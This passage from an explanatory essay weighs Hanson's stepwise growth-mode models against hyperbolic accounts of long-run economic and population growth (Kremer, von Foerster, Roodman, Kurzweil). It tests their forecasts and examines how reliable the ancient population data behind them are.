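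The story fits the sum of exponentials well. In that model the industrial term makes up about 0.3% of world product in 1750, 2% in 1800, 11% in 1850 and 44% in 1900. An economist in 1750 could have overlooked it or taken it for a curiosity.

It also roughly fits farming in the CES model, where the power of 2.4 means the two parts partly replace each other. Combining a hunting economy of 100 with a farming economy of 100 gives 133, less than their sum. This makes sense because, as Hanson points out, farmers and hunters competed for the same land and labour.

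This account fails for industry in the CES model. With a power of 0.094, combining 100 with 100 gives about 160,000. In 2020, when the old and new parts are equal, each amounts to only about one part in 1,600 of world product, and the rest comes from their interaction. The results are even less plausible for earlier dates. Even if the old part in 1750 was worth a billion people at subsistence, the new part was worth less than a thousandth of one person, yet in the model it had already nearly doubled world product.

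So x and y can't be farms and factories. Finney had asked whether the world's farms really still produced more than its industry, as the model's date seemed to imply. In the May version, Hanson concedes that the date makes sense only if much of the non-farming economy counts as part of the old mode. He suggests that the change was gradual because better farming freed workers for industry while industrial technology improved farming. This explains why the two would help each other, but if they interact this strongly, no identifiable sector takes over. It would be more natural to treat x and y as two ingredients in all production, though the model doesn't identify those either.

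Hanson looks for the new sector in history by searching for something that grew at the new rate before the economy did. His candidate is science. According to the historian of science Derek de Solla Price, the number of scientific journals doubled every 15 years from about 1750, which is the modern economy's pace. In the hundred years before 1750, the numbers of journals and scientific societies had doubled roughly every 30 years.

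Science has no single growth rate, so some measure of it was likely to roughly match the economy's 15-year doubling time. In 1998 Hanson quoted Price's summary, which gives a doubling time of about 10 years for a loose definition of scientific work, 15 for a stricter one and 20 for work of very high quality. Hanson suggests that a very broad measure of scientific activity might be the right one to compare with the CES model's 6.3 years, but the fastest growth he cites is in the number of American engineers, which doubled every ten years.

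Later evidence also casts doubt on the steady 15-year doubling. In *Growth rates of modern science*, Bornmann and Mutz (2014) took about 38 million publications from 1980 to 2012 and sorted the 756 million works in their reference lists by year. They used a statistical procedure to find the dates at which growth changed. The number of cited works grew by less than 1% a year until about 1750, by just under 3% until the period between the world wars, and by about 8% from then until the start of this century. From 1750 to 1930, growth of 3% a year gives roughly a 200-fold increase, while doubling every 15 years gives an increase of about 4,000-fold.

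Researchers rarely cite very old papers. As Bornmann and Mutz note, this means that counting cited papers makes early science look smaller than it was and so exaggerates its growth. The true rate would then be even further below Price's. Both counts could also be right, since one is of journals and the other is of cited papers.

Even at just under 3% a year, science was growing faster than the economy, which grew at 0.7% a year in 1750 and 1.7% in 1850 according to the CES fit. Science could therefore still have been part of a small, fast-growing sector. But in Hanson's story the new sector grows at a constant rate while the economy catches up, and on this measure science sped up, first around the start of the Industrial Revolution and again in the twentieth century. This acceleration could equally mean that science and industry were speeding each other up.

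Hanson's simplest explanation for why a faster mode starts when it does is a minimum scale. A new way of growing becomes possible only when the economy reaches a certain size, density or level of technology. In another version, a larger economy has more chances to discover the new mode. Both are plausible, but the equations include neither, so a good fit is not evidence for a minimum scale. In the equations, the new part grows at its own rate from the beginning, and Hanson adjusts its starting size to fit the data.

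### What the models predict outside their data

Hanson tests both models by refitting them to only the data up to 1900, then comparing their forecasts with the next hundred years. World product grew 37-fold between 1900 and 2000. The sum of four exponentials predicts a 35-fold increase. The CES model predicts only a 22-fold increase, because it puts the midpoint of the industrial transition at about 2060 instead of 2020.

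Both forecasts are better than assuming no further acceleration. At the 1900 growth rate of about 2.6%, world product would have grown only 13-fold, so the models correctly predicted that growth would speed up. A hyperbola would have predicted this too, but Hanson doesn't report the same test for one. He had also seen the whole series when he decided to use four exponentials. In his full fit, the 15-year mode doesn't become the largest until 1903, so a forecaster in 1900 might well have left it out.

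The CES model got the date wrong, but its estimate of the final doubling time hardly changed, from 6.4 years with data up to 1900 to 6.3 years with all the data. Hanson concludes that growth rates are easier to estimate than timing. The agreement offers limited reassurance because both estimates rely on the lower half of an S-curve. In the full fit, the growth rate had climbed about 23% of the way to its final level by 1900 and 45% by 2000. An S-curve looks much like an exponential early on, so the data provide little information about how high it will level off.

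The years since 2000 provide a fresh test. Coefficient Giving's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* puts world output in 2019 at twice its level in 2000, or growth of 3.7% a year. That figure leaves out DeLong's adjustment for new kinds of goods, which adds 0.7 points and brings growth to about 4.4%. For the same years, the sum of exponentials implies 4.6% and the CES model 5.4%. Adjusted growth was about a point below the CES figure, and even further below the 5.7% that the CES model gives for 2020.

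The CES model also implies that the growth rate should now be rising by almost 0.3 percentage points a decade, faster than at any other time in the industrial transition, because the transition is at its midpoint, where an S-curve is steepest. But Coefficient Giving's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth* finds that income per person in the most technologically advanced countries has grown at about 2% a year since 1900, with no sign of acceleration and perhaps a recent slowdown.

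Hanson prefers the CES model, but the sum of exponentials did better on both tests. The low power in the CES fit, which makes its transition slow, may well reflect the spread of industry from country to country. Britain industrialised long before Japan, and averaging many quick transitions with different dates produces one slow transition for the world. But this doesn't make the fitted doubling time of 6.3 years plausible. If each country's own transition was quick, the first countries to industrialise should by now be growing at close to 11.6% a year. Their income per person is rising by 2% a year, or 2.7% with DeLong's 0.7 points added, so their populations would have to be growing by almost 9% a year.

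## The rival account of a single continuous acceleration

Hanson's equations take the growth rate of each mode as given, so they don't explain why the later modes are faster. The rival account derives the acceleration from one feedback loop that has run through most of human history. More people have more ideas, better ideas raise output, and higher output feeds more people. On this account, farming and industry are fluctuations in a single accelerating trend.

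### How the loop works

The loop depends on ideas being what economists call nonrival, meaning that any number of people can use the same one at once. Farmers have to take turns with a plough but can all use the idea of one, and inventing it takes the same effort however many of them use it. If every person has the same small chance of inventing something useful, a population twice as large makes twice as many inventions, and everyone can use them all.

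Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, builds a model of this from three assumptions:

1. Output depends on technology, A, and on the number of people, p, who work a fixed amount of land. It equals A times p^α, where α is less than 1 because each extra worker on the same land adds less than the one before.
2. Population adjusts until income per person is at a fixed level, as Thomas Malthus argued. Better technology therefore leads to more people, not richer ones.
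3. Everyone is equally likely to invent something, so technology grows at the rate gp, where g measures how inventive each person is.

Income per person is output divided by p, or A times p^(α−1). For this to stay fixed, technology has to grow at (1 − α) times the growth rate of population. Combining that with the third assumption gives

$$\frac{\dot{p}}{p} = \frac{g}{1-\alpha}\,p$$

The percentage growth rate of population is proportional to population itself. A world of 200 million people grows at twice the rate of a world of 100 million, whereas in exponential growth both would grow at the same rate.

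The economist David Roodman works through a similar loop for output in a 2020 post for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). His imaginary economy starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. Over a generation it reinvests enough to double all four. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, so output rises to 4. The economy now has four times as much to reinvest, so each input grows by 4 units, from 2 to 6, and output rises ninefold to 36. One more round would take output to 1,764. If technology had stayed at one unit throughout, output would have gone from 1 to 2, 4 and 8, which is ordinary exponential growth.

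### Solving for the date of infinity

Write c for the constant g/(1 − α). Kremer's equation becomes dp/dt = cp², and its solution for a starting population p₀ is

$$p(t) = \frac{p_0}{1 - c\,p_0\,t}$$

Population reaches infinity when the denominator reaches zero, at t = 1/(cp₀). Since cp₀ is the growth rate at the start, the number of years left is one divided by the current growth rate.

Suppose 3 billion people are increasing at 2% a year, roughly as in the early 1960s. The equation gives an infinite population after 50 years (1 divided by 0.02). The population reaches 6 billion after 25 years, when it is growing at 4% a year. It reaches 12 billion after another 12.5 years, when it is growing at 8%, and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before.

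The growth rate doesn't have to rise in proportion to size. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, lets it rise in proportion to size to the power B, which is r − 1 in Ord's equation. The time left is then 1/(B × the current growth rate). At 2% growth, that is 100 years if B is 0.5, compared with 50 if B is 1.

### Doomsday on Friday the 13th

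In November 1960, Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot of the University of Illinois published "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" in *Science*. They started from the usual biological assumption that crowding slows population growth because individuals compete for food and space, but argued that it could fail for humans. People communicate, so they can form coalitions until humanity acts almost like a single player in a game against nature, and a bigger coalition may play better.

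They let the growth rate rise with population and fitted the result to 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958. Their best fit was

$$N = \frac{179 \text{ billion}}{(2026.87 - t)^{0.99}}$$

where N is the number of people and t is the year. The exponent is almost exactly 1, the value that Kremer's simple model implies. The fitted date had a margin of 5.5 years either way, so the precise day was a joke. It was also von Foerster's birthday, according to IBTimes UK's *End of the World Today?* (2026).

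The three authors calculated that Charlemagne could have predicted the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30, each using the evidence available at the time.

The table compares their formula with later population estimates, in billions. The figures up to 1990 are Kremer's. The 2024 figure is the United Nations estimate that IBTimes UK cites, and the 2026 figure comes from TVOvermind's *Physicist Predicted In 1960 That Humanity Would Overwhelm Earth By 2026*.

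| Year | Doomsday formula | Estimated population |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| 1500 | 0.36 | 0.43 |
| 1800 | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| 1900 | 1.48 | 1.63 |
| 1960 | 2.79 | 3.02 |
| 1980 | 3.97 | 4.45 |
| 1990 | 5.03 | 5.33 |
| 2024 | 63 | 8.2 |
| 2026 | 205 | 8.3 |

For three decades the forecast was, if anything, too low. Umpleby revisited it in *Science* in 1987 under the title "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". Population fell below the forecast only around 1993, according to IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026). For the start of 2026, the formula gives about 25 times the actual population.

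The top row is somewhat suspect too. The paper reported a typical error of only 7%, but Kremer's figure for AD 1 is nearly twice what its formula gives. The close fit depended partly on which guesses about ancient populations were available.

Von Foerster and his colleagues thought doomsday could be avoided. They proposed a control mechanism, a "peoplo-stat", that would hold population steady by cutting the birth rate to about half its 1960 level. The global birth rate has since fallen by slightly more than half, without a worldwide control mechanism.

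### Kremer's million years

Kremer tested the loop on a much longer record, from a million years ago to 1990. It starts with 125,000 people, increasing by about 0.0003% a year. He regressed the growth rate in each of 37 periods on population at the start of the period. Each additional billion people was associated with an extra 0.524 percentage points of annual growth, and the fitted line passed almost exactly through the origin, as his model requires. If technology had advanced at a pace unrelated to population, the slope should have been zero.

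The positive slope is more certain than its exact value. Dropping the data from before 200 BC, or giving more weight to longer periods, keeps the slope between 0.50 and 0.55, but using eleven evenly spaced dates doubles it to 1.11. Kremer also points out that random errors in the population figures would tend to lower the slope. When a population estimate is too low, growth in the next period looks too high, so small populations seem to grow faster than they did.

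Kremer's findings count against the view that existing technology, rather than population, caused the acceleration by speeding up further invention. He finds that technology alone could produce the historical pattern only if its growth rate rose with roughly the cube of its level. Technology had about doubled since the Second World War, so its growth rate should have risen eightfold, but it did not rise by anything close to that.

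He also compares regions that had no contact, such as Eurasia and Africa (counted as one region), the Americas, Australia and Tasmania. Regions with more land, and hence more people to begin with, had faster technological progress. This is better evidence for a causal link than a single time series for the whole world, in which almost everything rises together, though there are only a handful of regions to compare.

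The relation had already failed by the 1980s. For the 1980 population of 4.45 billion, Kremer's slope implies growth of 2.3% a year, but actual growth that decade was 1.8%. For the 1990 population of 5.33 billion, the slope implies 2.8%.

### Later data, later dates

Researchers who fitted such curves to more recent data mostly got later dates. Johansen and Sornette (2001), in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, used population figures up to the end of the 1990s. Their plain power law reached infinity in 2078. When they added waves around the trend that grow shorter as the final date approaches, the best fit reached infinity in 2056.

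Their headline result is 2052, plus or minus 10 years. To get it, they refitted the curve after removing up to three points from either end of the data or adding one at the end. Seven of the eight versions roughly agreed, and the exception used data that stopped in 1970. This procedure measures how far the date moves when a few points change, but it gives little evidence about whether the formula is right. A second solution for the full data, at 2079, lies well outside the range.

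They ran a similar analysis on the Dow Jones share index from 1790 and got a date of 2053. Under that fit, the index would have reached 36,000 to 40,000 between 2018 and 2020, but it ended 2020 at about 30,600.

Johansen and Sornette attribute the shared date to links between population, capital and technology. In their equations, the stock of knowledge can reach infinity even when knowledge alone would not explode, because knowledge produces capital that funds more research. They interpret the singularity as a sign of an abrupt change of regime, not as a forecast of an infinite population, and suggest that humanity may already have entered this transition. This is sensible physics, but it makes the theory hard to test, since a slowdown before 2052 would fit it about as well as an explosion.

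Roodman's model is the most careful statistical treatment. Its data are estimates of world product from 10,000 BC, when 4 million people at subsistence produced $1.6 billion a year in 1990 dollars, to 2019, when the total was $73.6 trillion. In rough form, his equation is

$$\text{growth rate} = s\,y^B + \delta + \text{random shock}$$

where y is world product, s sets the strength of the loop and δ covers gains and losses that don't depend on size. The shocks make it possible to generate alternative histories. A plague or a drought may delay an invention, and the delay then affects everything after it. In one of twenty simulated histories the economy explodes by 3000 BC, and in others it still hasn't exploded by AD 5000.

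Roodman estimates B at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, so the growth rate rises with the size of the economy, but less than proportionally. The real series stays mostly between the 40th and 60th percentiles of 10,000 simulated histories. In simulations starting from 2019, the median year in which world product becomes infinite is 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way. In the fitted model, the chance that no explosion ever happens is one in 10^69, although Roodman had hoped that randomness would make the explosion avoidable. According to Davidson's *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, the same model gives even odds that world product will be growing by at least 30% a year by 2043.

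Staying near the middle of those simulations is a weaker test than it sounds, because they start in 10,000 BC and spread out over thousands of years. A history can therefore depart from the model for a century or two without leaving the middle band. Roodman also ran a stricter test, in which he fitted the model only to the data before a given date and then forecast the next figure. Actual world product in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the forecasts, and the figures for 1870 and 1913 were also above the 90th. The four figures since 1990 were all low. If the model were correct, the percentiles would be spread evenly between 0 and 100, without runs of high or low values.

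Recent growth has fallen well short of the curve. Without the random shocks, a B of 0.55 and an infinity 28 years away imply growth of about 6.5% in 2019, but actual growth has averaged 3.7% a year since 2000. The curve also implies that the economy should be accelerating rapidly by now, which it has not done for several decades.

Roodman doesn't treat the infinity as a forecast, because real innovations take time to spread, and an economy that grows in steps with delays between them gets very large without becoming infinite. In another version of his model, growth uses up natural resources faster than sunlight renews them, and the explosion turns into a collapse. He concludes that the human economy is less stable than it has looked over the last two centuries, and could spike or plunge.

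He also argues from theory that standard growth models produce steady growth because economists assume that technology, or the labour force, grows at a fixed rate set outside the model. If output can fund more of every input, including technology, steady growth almost never occurs. On this view, recent steady growth needs explaining more than the earlier acceleration does. A commenter on Coefficient Giving's post offered a simple explanation, that models of the early growth of anything tend to end in a slowdown and that Kremer had already adjusted his model to allow for one.

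### Why the loop broke

Kremer's simple model assumes that population instantly absorbs every gain in output, but there is a limit to how fast people can or will have children. While technology advanced slowly, population could keep pace and income stayed low. The feedback between population and technology kept speeding up technology until output grew faster than population could, and the surplus raised income per person.

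In poor societies, more income means more children survive, so population grows faster. Above some income level, further increases slow population growth instead. Kremer lists several reasons from the economic literature, including higher wages, which increase the income parents give up to spend time on children, and more years of education. As death rates fell, parents also needed fewer births to have the same number of surviving children. In his fuller model, population growth therefore rises for a long time, peaks and then declines, without famine or environmental collapse.

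World population growth peaked in the 1960s. Roodman puts the peak at 2.1% a year in 1968, and IBTimes UK cites about 2.3% for 1963. Origo's *Két hét múlva világvége?* (2026) reports that the United Nations now expects population to peak at 10.3 billion in 2084 and then fall. In the original loop, greater wealth led to a larger population and therefore more inventors. Births now fall as the world gets richer, so extra output no longer produces extra researchers through population growth.

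How much this slows technology depends on how hard new ideas are to find. Kremer considers a more general equation, which builds on a proposal by the economist Charles Jones:

$$\dot{A} = g\,p^{\psi}A^{\phi}$$

Here ψ (psi) sets how strongly research output depends on the number of people, and φ (phi) how strongly it depends on existing technology. If φ is below 1, a fixed population adds a smaller percentage to technology each year. Kremer shows that a φ of 0.4 and a ψ of 1.2 fit both halves of history. While extra output still raises the population, those values make the population's growth rate proportional to its size, so population follows a hyperbola. Once population grows at its own rate n, technology's growth rate settles at 2n. Population growth of 1% a year then supports technological growth of 2%, and a constant population eventually supports none.

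So one equation can produce both the long acceleration and the steady growth after it. Growth can be hyperbolic even when ideas get harder to find, depending on whether more output leads to more researchers.

Scott Alexander took up the idea in a 2019 essay, "1960: The Year the Singularity Was Cancelled", which he labelled "very speculative" in the SSC Podcast version (2019). He argues that slower population growth caused the slowdown in technology and the economy. The Roots of Progress' *Exponential growth is the baseline* agrees that continued growth needs ever more researchers, and that their number can't grow faster than the population forever. But it finds the evidence for Alexander's thesis loose and calls the question open.

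Researchers are a small part of the population, so their number can keep rising for decades after population growth slows, as more people get an education and more countries do research. The slowdown should therefore affect technology late and gradually.

Roodman has a different doubt. Income per person in the United States has grown at about 1.7% a year since 1820, while population growth fell from 2.9% to 0.7%. If income growth depended on population growth, he suggests, it should have slowed. But ideas cross borders. Kremer stresses this point, saying that Belgium is rich because it can use technology invented elsewhere. American technology likewise depends on the population of every country that does research, and world population growth was rising for most of those two centuries.

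If the loop broke because output stopped producing researchers, anything that turned output into research again could restart it. Roodman thinks AI is the most plausible candidate. The same equation also appears in models of AI research.

### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil gave the idea of continuous acceleration its most popular form in his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* and his 2001 essay "The Law of Accelerating Returns". His feedback loop depends on tools instead of births, so the demographic break doesn't directly count against it. He argues that when a technology approaches its limits, people invent another to replace it, as transistors replaced vacuum tubes. He expects a singularity around 2045.

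His mathematical model concerns computing. The computing power that a dollar buys, V, is proportional to the world's knowledge of how to build computers, W. Knowledge grows in proportion to V multiplied by the amount spent on computation, N. If N is constant, knowledge grows exponentially. Kurzweil has spending grow exponentially too, at a rate n from a starting level N₀, which gives

$$W = W_0 \exp\!\left[\frac{kN_0}{n}\left(e^{nt}-1\right)\right]$$

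where k is a constant. This is doubly exponential growth, in which the growth rate itself grows exponentially. Suppose that a quantity starts at 1 with a growth rate of 10% a year, and the growth rate doubles every ten years. The quantity is about 4 after ten years, 76 after twenty, 24,000 after thirty and 2.5 billion after forty.

The curve never becomes infinite, and Kurzweil does not claim that it will. In his account, growth rates remain finite but become so extreme that the change looks like a rupture in history to people who have not enhanced themselves. His singularity therefore depends on how fast change seems to the people living through it, and the curve has no special point at 2045 or any other year.

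In his equations, W never reaches infinity because spending grows at a fixed rate, whatever computers can do. If spending rose in proportion to knowledge, as it might if better computers made the world richer, W would follow a hyperbola and reach infinity at a finite date. Economists similarly keep their models stable by setting the growth of technology from outside the model. Population models allow the same choice. Roodman notes that a 1988 model by the demographer Ronald Lee, on which Kremer built, also gives double exponentials that never reach a singularity.

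Kurzweil's best-known numerical claim is that the twenty-first century would contain about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of 2001. Ordinary exponential growth is enough to produce this figure, without double exponential growth. If the rate of progress doubles every decade, and each decade counts at the rate it ends with, the total is 10 × (2 + 4 + … + 1,024) = 20,460 years.

For the longer past, he relies on charts of milestones, from the first living cells to the personal computer. Each chart plots the time until the next event against how long ago the event happened, with both axes logarithmic. The points fall close to a straight line, so the gaps between events shrink steadily towards the present.

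Critics object that people remember and record recent events in more detail. Suppose a historian lists ten great events from the last hundred years, ten from the nine hundred before that, and ten from the nine thousand before that. The chart will show a nearly straight line even if important events happened at a constant rate. A historian in 1500 with the same habits would have drawn the same line, ending in 1500.

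Kurzweil replied by plotting fifteen lists from other sources, including the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and the astronomer Carl Sagan, and found the same pattern in all of them. This answers the charge that he picked events to suit his law. It is a much weaker answer to the objection about memory, because the lists' compilers all looked back from roughly the same moment and knew more about the recent past.

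Kurzweil's charts also conflict with his own formula. Read literally, the charts put the singularity at the date they were published, while his equations never reach one. A straight line on the charts can mean that the gap to the next milestone is always the same fraction of the time left before the present. Infinitely many milestones then have to fit in before the day he drew the chart. The same thing happens in an earlier series by François Meyer, who, Roodman reports, marked four upswings in human development in 1947, at 4500 BC, 550 BC, AD 1100 and AD 1750. The gaps are about 3,950, 1,650 and 650 years, each roughly 0.4 times the one before. If the pattern continued, the next upswing would come around 2010, and infinitely many more would follow before about 2180.

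## Whether the historical record can tell steps from a smooth curve

Hanson's account and the single-curve account both have growth far faster now than in 1500, so the modern acceleration doesn't favor either. They differ on the thousands of years before it. In Hanson's fit, the growth rate rose as farming took over, had nearly leveled off by 3650 BC, and then stayed flat until industry began to matter. On a single curve, the growth rate should have kept rising as long as the population grew.

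World population went from about 4 million in 10,000 BC to about 430 million in 1500, roughly a hundredfold increase. Kremer's model, in which the growth rate is proportional to population, implies that the growth rate also rose a hundredfold. Roodman's exponent of 0.55 implies a thirteenfold rise, if output kept pace with population. Part of that rise came before 3650 BC, a period in which Hanson also expects the growth rate to rise. Hanson expects almost no change in the growth rate between AD 1 and 1500. Population grew only about two and a half times in those years, so Roodman's exponent implies that the growth rate rose by just two thirds. We would need good population figures to distinguish that from no rise.

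### Where the ancient figures come from

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), the researcher Ben Garfinkel checked the quality of the population figures behind Kremer's paper and reviewed archaeological series that he believes economists had not analysed before. He traced Kremer's figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC to a single speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier.

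Other series are no better, because their compilers mostly adjusted each other's numbers. Newberry (2023) compared six of them in *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history?* and found that very few, if any, are independent. Many authors start from the *Atlas of World Population History*, which Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones published in 1978. McEvedy and Jones relied on estimates from the 1940s, and based their figures for the time before 10,000 BC partly on how densely gorillas live today. HYDE, a database that many recent papers use, largely repeats the atlas for earlier centuries. DeLong built his output series on Kremer's population figures, and Hanson used DeLong's series, so Kremer and Hanson fitted competing curves to much the same guesses.

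Guinnane (2021), in *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World*, calls the figures before 1500 in McEvedy and Jones's atlas "little more than guesses" for most countries. A blog post, *Economists vs Historians on Economic History* (2015), makes the more damaging claim that McEvedy and Jones tended to assume exponential growth and chose numbers to match. This is only the blogger's judgement, but if it is right, some of the steadiness that Hanson finds in the farming era came from the compilers' assumption. The data release *Anthropogenic land-use estimates for the Holocene; HYDE 3.2* has only one figure per thousand years before AD 1, which hides any shorter surge or collapse.

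The figure for AD 1 matters most, because it divides the farming era in two. Published estimates range from 150 to 330 million, according to a reference page at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne. The table changes only the AD 1 figure and keeps those for 10,000 BC and 1500 fixed.

| Population in AD 1 | Annual growth, 10,000 BC to AD 1 | Annual growth, AD 1 to 1500 |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 150 million | 0.036% | 0.070% |
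| 170 million (Kremer) | 0.037% | 0.062% |
| 330 million | 0.044% | 0.018% |

With the lowest estimate, growth nearly doubled after AD 1. With the highest, it fell by more than half.

### What Garfinkel found before 1700

Garfinkel fitted the equation

$$\frac{\dot{P}}{P} = aP^b$$

to the old population series, where P is population. Here b plays the part of Roodman's B, so Kremer's model has a b of 1 and exponential growth a b of 0. With data from 10,000 BC to 1700, Garfinkel got a range for b of roughly −0.2 to 0.5. This excludes Kremer's value and narrowly excludes Roodman's. It is still a very wide range. Over a hundredfold rise in population, a b of 0.5 means that the growth rate rose tenfold, while a b of −0.2 means that it fell by 60%. Growth may have been steady over those millennia, but the regression doesn't establish that it was.

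The figures are unevenly spaced in time, so he also weighted each by the length of the period it covers. With these weights, b was clearly above 0 for most of the series, but almost entirely because of one slow period, from 10,000 to 5000 BC. Without that period, b was again indistinguishable from 0 until about the Industrial Revolution. Leaving it out is fair in a comparison with Hanson, who also expects slow growth before farming took over.

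The estimate of b from the whole series, including the last three centuries, is clearly positive, as Kremer found. Garfinkel points out that a single jump would also produce a positive b, as in an invented history with no growth before 1700 and steady 2% growth afterwards. Kremer's regression on the full data therefore can't by itself distinguish a long smooth rise from one step.

Garfinkel concluded that there is very little evidence for hyperbolic growth before industry, and that a one-off change around the Industrial Revolution fits at least as well. He leans towards the one-off change, mainly because of what economic historians write about it. This only partly supports Hanson. Garfinkel calls a series of exponentials the neatest alternative to a hyperbola, but he thinks a messier version is most likely, in which growth in each era rises and falls irregularly below some rough upper limit.

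### Roodman's reply

Roodman, who had commented on a draft, replied under the published review. His first objection, which Garfinkel accepted, was that Garfinkel had concentrated on rejecting a value of 1 for b, although any value above 0 still gives hyperbolic growth.

Roodman's larger objection concerns what it means for a curve to fit. Suppose someone claims that population follows a curve f, plus an error e:

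$$y = f(t) + e$$

Any curve f fits the data if the modeller assumes nothing about the error term e. Roodman suggests the Manhattan skyline as an example. It would miss nearly every data point, but e would absorb the misses. To compare curves, a modeller has to state how the errors behave, for example that each one is independent of the last. An S-curve that levels off in 1950 would then fit poorly, because it would be too low in every later decade, and independent errors would hardly ever all fall on the same side. With the errors specified, the modeller can also calculate how probable the data are under each model.

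By this standard, Hanson's fits are incomplete. He compared average errors without modelling their source, and the largest errors persist for centuries, so they are plainly not independent. Kremer did check his errors for independence, and Roodman cites that check to defend Kremer's regression against Garfinkel's criticism. Roodman's own model does specify its random shocks, but after it forecast 1820 poorly, he accepted that growth may be best seen as speeding up in episodes.

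Roodman also complained that nobody had derived the episodes from a simple theory. Taken literally, Hanson's sum of exponentials implies that the seeds of every later revolution already existed two million years ago. Garfinkel answered that economists do have models with a sudden change, though he doesn't endorse any particular one. In one kind, industry overtakes agriculture once technology reaches a certain level, and the growth rate then rises.

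The AI researcher Paul Christiano defended the smooth curve in the same discussion. He argued that population grew about fivefold from AD 1 to 1700, and that growth at that pace since 10,000 BC would have multiplied it by 13,000 before AD 1. No plausible error is that large, so growth must have sped up. But he conceded that the argument is fragile, because if population only doubled between AD 1 and 1500, the same calculation gives a hundredfold increase before AD 1, which is quite possible. Also, since the calculation starts in 10,000 BC, the speedup could reflect Hanson's farming transition as easily as a smooth rise.

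Christiano and Garfinkel also differ in how much weight they give recent centuries. Christiano expects the growth rate to change about once every few doublings of the economy, so on his view the last 500 years, which contain many doublings, are as informative as the 11,500 years before them. Growth mostly kept accelerating during those 500 years. Garfinkel's unweighted regressions don't give the recent past this extra weight, and he thinks a slow, uneven transition would produce much the same acceleration.

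### Farming as a new growth rate or a one-off gain

Archaeologists can estimate population without the atlas. Larger populations leave more charcoal, bone and other material that laboratories can date, so researchers add up the radiocarbon dates for a region and correct for the decay of older remains. In *Agriculture, population growth, and statistical analysis of the radiocarbon record*, Zahid, Robinson and Kelly did this with 7,900 dates from Wyoming and Colorado. Between 13,000 and 6,000 years ago, the forager population there grew by about 0.04% a year, doubling about every 1,700 years. European societies that were taking up farming in the same period grew at the same rate.

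This is a problem for Hanson's account, because a rate of 0.04% is half his estimate for farming but about 130 times his estimate for hunting. If it holds for foragers in general, most of the increase that he credits to farming happened without it. Zahid and colleagues suggest that the global climate or human biology determined the growth rate. Their result also fits poorly with Kremer's loop, which implies that Eurasia should have grown faster than North America because its connected population was much larger.

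*Demographic history of the Jomon people* (2026) also reports genetic signs of a population expansion among foragers in prehistoric Japan between 13,000 and 8,000 years ago. But geneticists measure effective population size, which depends on how varied people's ancestry is and can fall even while the number of people rises.

Other evidence does link farming with faster growth, but only for a limited time. In *The Neolithic Demographic Transition in Europe*, the share of young skeletons in cemeteries suggests that the population was stationary before farming, grew for about 720 years after it arrived, and then stayed stable for nearly a thousand years. *Multiproxy bioarchaeological data reveals interplay between growth, diet and population dynamics* (2023) reports that the population of the central Mediterranean rose markedly when farming arrived about 8,100 years ago and peaked 600 years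 later. Garfinkel found similar surges, followed by flat or falling populations, in many of the radiocarbon studies he read.

A surge followed by a plateau raises the level of population, but a growth mode in Hanson's sense requires a permanently higher growth rate. Farming reached different regions at different times, so a long series of local surges could add up to steady growth for the world. The pace of that growth would then depend on how fast farming spread and improved, and no single farming society would need to have grown steadily at Hanson's rate.

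Short surges in population growth are easy to explain because a small change in births can have a large effect. Zahid and colleagues calculate that foragers needed 4.11 births per woman to grow by 0.04% a year, and that 4.15 births would double the growth rate. *Life History Transitions at the Origins of Agriculture* (2020) cites a study of 200 cemeteries that estimates a much larger rise in the Levant, from 4.5 to 10 births per woman. Deaths must soon have risen almost as much, or the population would have exploded.

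Christiano doubts that radiocarbon counts can track growth when people are changing how they live and what they leave behind. *Why are population growth rate estimates of past and present hunter–gatherers so different?* (2020) examines how well the methods measure growth. Garfinkel gave about a one in three chance that the counts are useless for choosing between the two accounts.

Two recent papers on world population find a step near the date that Hanson's model gives for farming. Drozd-Rzoska, Sojecka and Rzoska (2025), in *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene*, filtered scattered estimates into 206 figures and found two stretches of roughly exponential growth, with the rate rising by a factor of about 4.5 after 5500 BC. An earlier paper from the same group, *Verhulst-type equation and the universal pattern for global population growth* (2025), puts the step at 4700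 BC, with a factor of 4.6. Both dates fall within Hanson's farming transition, but the growth rate in his fit rises by a factor of about 250. The papers also find that population stayed level for five or six centuries around the time of the Roman Empire, which fits neither a steady farming mode nor a smooth acceleration.

### Hanson's test on the Stone Age

In *Testing My Growth Model*, Hanson tried to test his model on even earlier evidence. He says it predicts that growth accelerated smoothly from about 100,000 years ago until farming was near full speed about 5,000 years ago, much as growth accelerated from 1600 to 1900. He contrasts this with the view that human behaviour went through a comparable revolution about 50,000 years ago. To support his model, he quotes a news report that hunters made stone-pointed spears 200,000 years earlier than archaeologists had thought, and that a 20,000-year-old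 settlement in Jordan contained many artifacts typical of much later sites.

The prediction doesn't come from his fitted curve, in which growth doesn't speed up 100,000 years ago. As late as 10,000 BC, the growth rate is only 2% above its hunting level, 0.00032% a year instead of 0.00031%. Most of the climb to farming's growth rate comes after about 6000 BC.

It seems to come instead from his assumption that transitions are equally sudden relative to the old economy's doubling time. The 300 years from 1600 to 1900 are about a third of a farming-era doubling, and a third of a hunting-era doubling is about 75,000 years, close to the 95,000 he allows. But by that measure, the farming transition in his own fitted curve is far more sudden than the industrial one, so the Stone Age evidence can't support both the curve and the assumption.

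The evidence is also a poor test of both steps and a smooth curve. It counts against a sudden revolution 50,000 years ago, which would have been an extra growth mode, but a single accelerating curve predicts gradual change too. The same news report traces modern behaviour back some 300,000 years, long before Hanson's acceleration begins. Tools show what people could make, but they are weak evidence of how fast population or output grew.

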